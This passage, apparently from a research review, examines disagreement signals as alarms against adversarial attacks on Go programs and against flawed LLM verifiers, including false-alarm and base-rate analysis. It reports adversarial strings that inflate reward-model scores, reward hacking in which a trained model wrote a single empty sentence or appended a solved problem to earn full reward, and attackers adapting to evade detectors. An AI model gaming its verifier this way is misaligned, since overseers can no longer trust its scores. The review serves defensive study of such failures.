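At 16 solutions, the new search recovered nearly all of the loss, but with one solution it did worse than ordinary search. Near-random selection had also helped in the earlier study, so some of the improvement may come from randomness rather than from identifying where the verifier is unreliable. A version that always kept the candidates with the highest sum of score and uncertainty did worse than the ordinary value model. Yu and colleagues also report that uncertainty helped little on MATH, where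 the verifier was poor, and that a prediction with low uncertainty can still be wrong.

Song and colleagues show how such a signal can expose an error. In a search on MATH, the verifier scored a step with a calculation error 0.85 and a correct one 0.76. They repeated the scoring with different parts of the verifier's network randomly switched off. The standard deviation of the scores was about 0.18 for the wrong step and about 0.03 for the correct one. Their search treats a candidate as unfamiliar when this spread passes a threshold, and scores it again if it looks promising.

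Repeated scoring takes fairly little compute. On the hardware used in the paper, generating one step took as long as about 18 passes through the verifier, so completing a solution that needs ten more steps would take as long as about 180 passes. The paper judges the method by the accuracy of the final answers, which rose, but this doesn't show how many bad steps the threshold catches or how many good ones it flags.

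### Conflict as a detector of honest mistakes

No published study seems to have tested a warning signal that compares the generator, the verifier and completed attempts on the same problems. A few studies have tested disagreement between two judgements as a warning, mostly of ordinary mistakes.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second language model read the first model's answer and measured how unlikely it found each word or word fragment. Their score is

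exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p₂(yₜ)),

where T is the number of fragments and p₂(yₜ) is the probability that the second model gives to fragment yₜ after reading everything before it. A score of 2 is what an answer would get if the second model gave every fragment a probability of 50%. The second model generates nothing, so the check needs only one pass.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In the highlighted GSM8K results, it was between 0.65 and 0.70. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal.

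An AUROC of 0.73 is well above chance but too low for a reliable alarm. If the scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of right answers catches only about 22% of wrong ones. Catching 80% of the wrong answers would require flagging about half of the right ones.

Chen and colleagues compared a verifier's choice of plan with the plan that came up most often among the generator's attempts. On 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks in each set of attempts, the most common plan was wrong even though a correct one was available. A verifier that could read the tools' specifications replaced a wrong plan with a correct one 90 times, but replaced a correct plan with a wrong one 175 times. When exactly one of the two choices was right, it was therefore the most common plan about two-thirds of the time. These figures don't give the precision of an alarm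 based on disagreement, because conflicts where both choices were wrong would also count as successful warnings.

Disagreement among several judges can be a better reason to call a verifier. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes panels of language models that vote on whether a piece of code is correct. It reports that calling a verifier on only 16.2% of queries, chosen for their close votes, raised accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%. That is a net gain of about one correct decision for every five calls.

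Close votes are a poor guide to which verdicts need checking when the voters share an error. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates the effect for nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, except in the 10% of cases where something misleads them all. If each is wrong 80% of the time in those cases, checking close votes leaves 7.93% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.06% for the same number of random checks. If each is wrong 90% of the time in those cases, checking close votes does worse than random checks, leaving 9.98% wrong compared with 9.41%. This is because the voters then agree so strongly on the wrong answer that they split five to four in fewer than 1% of the misleading cases, compared with about 8% of ordinary ones.

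Better generators may make this problem worse. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers on solutions from 15 generators and found that strong generators tend to carry an early mistake through a coherent solution, which verifiers accept. Weak generators contradict themselves more often, and verifiers catch this. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models also had trouble noticing missing steps, detecting only 30–68% of omissions compared with 70–94% of contradictions that the researchers had inserted into reasoning.

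Using independently trained models should reduce shared errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes measuring confidence by the share of such models that agree, so that a system can decline to answer when agreement is low. This works only to the extent that the models' errors differ, and separately trained Go programs misjudged the same rings of stones.

### Solutions chosen to fool the verifier

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) searched for text that would raise a verifier's score for flawed solutions to competition problems. They optimised a string of 100 word fragments on eight solutions and tested it on eight others. The string raised the average score from Skywork-1.5B, a small process reward model, from 0.305 to 0.924. The same method raised the score from the larger Skywork-7B only from 0.320 to 0.377, and it lowered the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a verifier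 from another developer.

Disagreement might expose this attack. The string is not natural text, so a generator would presumably give it a very low probability while the verifier gave it a high score. A second verifier might also reject it, but Tiwari and colleagues attacked each verifier separately and did not test whether one string gets high scores from several.

The generator and verifier can stop disagreeing if the generator learns to exploit the verifier. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model using only a verifier's scores as its reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen verifier, the reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem. After this training, the generator gives such outputs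 high probability and the verifier gives them high scores, so the failure is visible only when the outputs are compared with the correct answers.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a similar failure in which a model appended an unrelated, already solved problem to its solution. The verifier graded the extra problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the test was close to zero.

An experiment by Tiwari and colleagues suggests a signal that could still work after such training. When they reworded the exploiting model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score from Skywork-1.5B fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the score from Skywork-7B by only 0.02 on average. A large drop after rewording might therefore indicate that a solution scored well because of its style, much as unequal values for mirrored chess positions reveal an error. However,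 the two changes were measured with different verifiers, and Tiwari and colleagues used the test to explain the high rewards, not to detect individual cases. The test also wouldn't detect a solution that exploits the verifier through its content.

A search can exploit a verifier without an adversary or any further training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the common method of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Generating more answers can lower the quality of the chosen one, because the search has more chances to find an answer that the verifier overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reduces this effect by training a separate predictor on familiar answers and subtracting its prediction error from the score. This can penalise an overrated answer even when the generator and the verifier agree on it, but only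 if the answer is unfamiliar enough to produce a high prediction error.

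## False alarms, missed alarms and the cost of responding

An alarm that catches real attacks can still be useless if it also sounds in most ordinary games, or if responding to it costs more than the attacks do. The cases so far differ in which judgements conflicted, what the conflict indicated and how much search it took to produce one:

| Case | What conflicted | What it indicated | Search needed | In time? |
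|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass attack | Value estimate and search, while prior and value agreed | An error under attack | 8 to 32 visits | Yes, if the search also finds another move |
| Gift attack | A 512-visit search and a deeper one | An error under attack | More than 1,024 visits | Probably |
| Altered Go boards | The agent and a referee | An error on an unnatural board | 800 visits and a hint | Not tested on whole games |
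| Cyclic attack | A 1,600-visit search and a deeper one | An error under attack | 5,000 to 500,000 visits, though a billion failed against a stronger adversary | Only at the last saving move |
| Solved games, Grupen and colleagues | Search policy and values one move ahead | Often no error, even in familiar positions | 25 visits in tic-tac-toe | Not tested |
| Video games, Filos and colleagues | Value estimates at several depths | Unfamiliar levels, on average | Up to five simulated steps | Available before the agent acts |
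| AlphaGo's move 37 | Prior and search | A good move | A normal search | Nothing to warn of |
| Language models with a verifier | Scores before and after completing a solution | Ordinary mistakes, weakly | One completed attempt per candidate | Before the final answer |

The entries for the pass and gift attacks are inferences from win rates. None of these cases gives a false-alarm rate for a disagreement alarm in normal Go games, so the calculations below use assumed rates.

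### How often a harmless game triggers the alarm

A game of Go lasts around 250 moves, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so each player makes about 125. Suppose an alarm flags 1% of harmless positions and its false alarms are independent of each other. It would then sound at least once in about 72% of harmless games (1 − 0.99¹²⁵). Reducing that to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,400 moves.

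False alarms are probably not independent, because a fight can make the network and the search disagree for several moves. If false alarms came in runs of five, a 1% rate would mean about one run every four games, and only about 22% of harmless games would have an alarm. The agent would still have to respond to an average of 1.25 alarms per game.

A simple signal would probably have a false-alarm rate much higher than 1%. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) searched positions from 19×19 Go with 6,400 simulations each and recorded when the choice of move settled. In more than 62% of positions it was settled from the start, meaning that the network's favourite and every move the search later preferred were as good as the final choice, or nearly so. In the remaining positions, up to 38%, the search preferred a clearly worse move at some point. This is the closest available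 measurement of how often search and network disagree in ordinary play, and it roughly fits the 30% estimated earlier from the prior alone. An alarm that sounded whenever the preferred move changed to a clearly better one could therefore flag more than a third of ordinary positions.

### Precision and the base rate

Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most alarms can be false, because harmless positions vastly outnumber exploit-prone ones. Suppose that one position in 10,000 is exploit-prone, and that the alarm catches 80% of these and flags 1% of the others. In a million positions, it would catch 80 of the 100 exploit-prone ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.8% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 12,500 harmless positions.

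The assumed base rate may be too high for ordinary play. KataGo's developer estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. If each such game has one deciding position, these positions make up fewer than one in 125,000, and the precision for this kind of weakness would be below 0.07%.

The next table accounts for opponents who try to exploit the agent. It assumes that every attacked game contains one exploit-prone position among the agent's 125 moves, while the other games keep the rate of one in 10,000. The alarm still catches 80% of exploit-prone positions and flags 1% of harmless ones.

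| Share of games attacked | Exploit-prone positions | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1 in 5,600 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,120 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 1 in 250 | 25% |
| All | 1 in 125 | 39% |

The same alarm is therefore about 50 times as precise against a dedicated attacker as in ordinary play. But an attacker chooses which positions to create. If the attacker targets every game and favours positions of which the alarm detects only 10%, precision falls from 39% to about 7%.

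At these rates, an alarm at some point in a game is almost no evidence that the game was attacked. The alarm would sound in 94% of attacked games, but also in 72% of harmless ones. If one game in 100 is attacked, a game with at least one alarm has a 1.3% chance of having been attacked, barely above the 1% base rate.

Computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) assumes a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If each group of ten records counts as one event, two events in 100,000 are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. When attacks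 are this rare, reducing false alarms matters much more than catching a few more attacks.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour all missed the requirement by at least a factor of ten, while some that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to meeting it. A disagreement alarm is more like a detector of unusual behaviour, since it has no description of the attack. A detector for rings on a Go board would be a signature detector, and like the others of that kind, it would work only for attacks that someone has already found.

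Requiring more than one signal before acting can reduce false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem, that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless, and analyses policies based on waiting times. In Go, the agent could wait for alarms on two consecutive moves before responding. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 1% of moves, they would trigger a response in only about 1.2% of harmless games. But waiting leaves less time to respond. In a cyclic attack, a shallow and a deep search may first disagree at the last move that could save the game, and an agent that waited for confirmation would lose.

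### The price of comparing searches

Comparing the prior with an ordinary search takes almost no extra compute, but comparing it with a much deeper search takes a lot. The victim would have needed 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, about 300 times as many, to flag at least nine of Wang and colleagues' ten cyclic positions.

A player who used 500,000 visits for all 125 moves would need 62.5 million visits per game, compared with 200,000 normally. Ten million visits take over an hour, so each search would take more than three minutes and a full game more than six hours.

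A cheaper method is to let a cheap signal decide which positions deserve the deep search. If the deep search takes k times the normal number of visits and the agent runs it on a share q of its moves, the total cost is about

1 + q · k

times the normal budget. With k = 300 and q = 1%, this is about 4 times normal, or roughly four extra minutes per game. But if the cheap signal were any clear improvement in the preferred move, which could flag up to 38% of positions, the cost could rise to about 115 times normal. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter.

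The second stage can also remove false alarms. Suppose that the first-stage signal catches 80% of exploit-prone positions and flags 1% of the rest, as before, and that the deep search confirms 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. Together they catch 72% of exploit-prone positions, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, and precision in ordinary play rises from 0.8% to 6.7%. About 12% of harmless games would still contain a confirmed false alarm. The 10% is a guess and could be too low, because the first-stage signal would select unsettled positions, where a deeper search is more likely to change the result even if the position isn't exploit-prone.

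Two-stage checking can't catch anything that the first stage misses. During most of a cyclic attack, the prior, the value estimate and a short search probably agree. If the quick first stage flags only 10% of the decisive positions, the two stages together will catch at most 10%, however deep the second search is. This is the method's main weakness, because the first stage is least likely to trigger the deep search during the attacks that most need it.

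The agent could also run the deep search on a random 1% of the moves where the disagreement signal gave no warning, which would raise total computation to about 7 times normal. Such a small sample would do little to protect any particular game, but over thousands of games a developer could use it to estimate how many errors the signal misses, among those a deeper search can find.

### Searching longer

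The least drastic response to an alarm is to search for longer. Go programs did this before AlphaGo, as a way to divide limited time among their moves. *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go* (Huang, Coulom and Lin, 2010) describes a rule for an "unstable evaluation". When its time for a move runs out, the program checks whether the most visited move also has the highest average value. If it doesn't, the program extends the search.

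Suppose one move has 1,000 visits and an average of 55%, while another has 400 visits and an average of 60%. The search probably found the second move late and is still shifting visits towards it. Stopping now would select the first move, although the newer evidence favours the second. Huang and colleagues tested several time-management rules in 19×19 Go and found that good time management can greatly affect playing strength.

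A simpler rule may help more. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Baier and Winands, 2016) compared time-management strategies in Go, Connect Four, Othello and two other games. The most effective in all five was STOP, which ends the search when no other move could overtake the most-visited one, even if it received all the remaining visits. The program can then spend the saved time on later moves. Because further search could not have changed the choice, STOP needs no threshold and causes no false alarms in the usual sense. Its success suggests that much of the benefit of dividing time well comes from not wasting it on settled positions.

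The leftover visits could also be used as a check. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes a rule that gives them all to the second most visited move and then plays whichever of the top two moves has the better average. Suppose a program has a budget of 1,600 visits, and after 1,300 of them the leader has 1,000 and the second move has 300. STOP would skip the last 300. The alternative rule would give them to the second move, which would then have 600 and would be played if its average were better. This checks for a conflict between visits and values without exceeding the budget, but only between the two most visited moves.

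*Learning to Stop* goes further and trains a network to detect when a search has settled. For each move, the network receives the prior, the visit share, and the mean and spread of the values, along with the same search statistics for the latest half of the search. From these it predicts whether the program would at any point rank a clearly worse move first if it continued to its full budget. This is similar to a learned disagreement alarm, but it works in reverse, because the search stops if such a change is unlikely and continues otherwise.

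Most of the experiments used NoGo, with at least 2,048 games per setting. The opponent was the same program with a fixed number of simulations per move, and an equally strong program would win 50%:

| Program | Average simulations | Opponent's simulations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging from the position alone, before any search | 801 | 1,600 | 49% |
| Same, plus one check at 800 simulations | 591 | 1,600 | 48.5% |
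| Maximum raised to 4,000, one check at 800 | 1,584 | 1,600 | 61.4% |
| Maximum raised to 6,400, three checks | 2,453 | 6,400 | 46.5% |
| Ordinary search, no stopping rule | 2,400 | 6,400 | 34% |

In the third row, both programs used about the same amount of search on average, but the one that could vary the amount by position won 61.4% of games, an advantage of about 80 Elo. This is good evidence that signals from the prior and the search tree can identify ordinary positions where more search is worthwhile. The method also worked in 9×9 Go, starting from openings that the stopping networks hadn't trained on, though it saved less.

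A missed warning could lose the game. When Lan and colleagues used only the prior's confidence to decide which positions to search, the program did well while it still used most of its search budget. Below about 40% of that budget, it became weaker than a program that searched less on every move. They explain that some critical positions received no search, and that no amount of extra search on later moves could save the game. They therefore set the later thresholds to identify more than 96% of the positions that need more search. Even at 96%, a game with ten such positions would have about a one in three chance of including a miss.

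These results don't carry over to attacks. The correct answers in training came from the program's own full search, so a position counts as settled when the network and the full search agree on the same losing move. In a cyclic attack, a stopping rule trained this way would probably end the search early at the deciding move, because the prior is confident and the values hardly change. The rule could make the agent stronger against normal opponents but easier to exploit, though nobody seems to have tested this.

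### Playing safe, handing over and stopping

The other responses cost something other than computation. Let p be the precision of the alarm, s the chance that the response prevents the loss, L the size of that loss, and c the cost of responding. Responding is worthwhile on average when

p · s · L > c.

Suppose a response lowers the agent's chance of winning by 1 percentage point each time it is used, and saves half the games that would otherwise go from a near-certain win to a loss. L is then about 100 percentage points, and the response breaks even at a precision of 2%. It would lower the agent's win rate in ordinary play, where the precision above was 0.8%, but raise it if the agent were attacked in a tenth of games.

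**Playing safe** requires knowing which move is safe. KataGo's rule against early passing meets this condition, but it lowers KataGo's rating by about 27 Elo points at 2,048 visits per move, nearly as much as without search. Wang and colleagues say the rule also makes KataGo keep playing long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents. Applying the rule only when an alarm sounds could limit both drawbacks. Against a cyclic attack, the safe move is to rescue the ring, but a disagreement signal does not identify which group needs rescuing, and the agent already evaluates that group as safe.

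**Handing over to another program** helps only if that program doesn't share the error, and the other Go programs tested on rings misjudged them too. A person would be a better choice against this attack. Wang and colleagues say that in one game, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found moves that would have saved the victim. But a beginner who took over from KataGo would make the position worse on most other moves, so it would probably be better to ask the person whether any large group is in danger and then let KataGo choose the move.

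People also stop paying attention to unreliable alarms. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants would stop trusting a device if half of its alarms were false. He expects a security officer to learn to ignore such alarms, even with time to investigate each one, though he notes that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Even if every game were attacked, 61% of the assumed Go alarm's warnings would be false, which is more than half. False alarms don't make a program less responsive, so a deeper search is a better first response to an imprecise signal than a call to a person.

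Stopping is the most damaging response during a game, because an agent that stops has resigned. An opponent could also win by triggering the alarm instead of exploiting an error. When a player uses KataGo only to analyse finished games, the program could mark its evaluation as unreliable and continue. A false alarm would then take a few seconds of the player's attention, so a precision of a few percent might be acceptable.

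### Attackers who adapt to the alarm

An alarm that works against an existing attack may not work against the next one. This was a concern in early intrusion detection. Axelsson warns that a detector's makers can't keep its signatures secret once it is on sale, and that capable intruders will vary their methods to avoid detection. In the largest evaluation he discusses, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

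He also warns that an attacker can gradually teach a detector that learns from experience to accept illegitimate behaviour as normal. This would matter for a Go alarm if its developers kept adjusting the threshold using games against unknown opponents. He adds that false alarms can help an attacker, because staff who are used to them respond less carefully to a real one. A program would instead lose computing time. If each alarm led to a three-minute search, an opponent who triggered 20 of them by starting complicated but harmless fights would take an hour off the agent's clock.

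Training can remove a conflict even when nobody is targeting an alarm, as it did in the 2026 experiments where a language model learned to exploit its verifier. An adversary in Go that did target an alarm would often need only a rough imitation of the defence. Wang and colleagues' adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position but let KataGo escape because it assumed KataGo would play without search. The researchers then had the adversary repeat its decision in each position while simulating some of KataGo's search. It found the right move in two of the five positions with ten simulated visits, and in a third with 100. The other two required 10,000 and 100,000.

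A defence that an attacker can eventually beat may still increase the computation the attack needs. Wang and colleagues used another 1,155 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor to make the cyclic attack work against the May 2023 network, compared with 2,223 for the original attack. Each gain in win rate took more computation than it had against the earlier network, and they think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. An alarm could have a similar effect, but measuring it would require training an attack against the alarm.

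### The missing test

A proper test would need both attacked and normal games, with thresholds fixed before the alarm is run on either. Attacked games are easier to obtain, because Wang and colleagues have published many of their game records. The normal games should include opponents of different strengths, since weak and strong players produce different conflicts between policy, value and search. Researchers would also have to control for the stage of the game, as in the tests on video games.

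The program would search each position without the random noise used in training and save the prior, the value estimate, and the visit shares and average values after, say, 100, 1,600 and 100,000 visits. One set of games would be used to choose the thresholds and another to measure the results. Ideally, the first set would exclude one type of attack, such as the cyclic attack, because an alarm is meant to work before anyone has found the weakness.

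Supporting a lower false-alarm rate requires testing more normal games. If an alarm never sounds in n independent harmless positions, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take at least 300,000 positions, or 2,400 games of 125 moves each, and more if positions from the same game resemble each other.

Measuring lead time requires identifying the last move that could have saved each attacked game. A deeper search can't be the only way to find that move, because the test would then treat the search's own errors as correct. Go experts could identify the move without knowing when the alarm sounded, and exact solvers could check the positions that are simple enough. An alarm after the last saving move would count as a miss.

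The test should also measure whether responding to the alarm helps. One version of the agent would search longer when the alarm sounds, and a second would use the same number of extra visits on randomly chosen moves. Without this comparison, the general benefit of more search could be mistaken for a benefit of the alarm. The results would include the share of attacked games saved, the share of normal games interrupted and the change in strength against ordinary opponents.

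Finally, the researchers would retrain the adversary against the complete agent, including its alarm and response, starting from the attack that already works. Without this step, the test would measure only whether the alarm stops existing attacks. The researchers would report the adversary's win rate with and without the alarm at several levels of training computation. They would also report how often the alarm still sounded before the last move that could have saved the game. If the adversary needed ten times as much training to win half its games with the alarm in place, the alarm would be useful even though it could be beaten.
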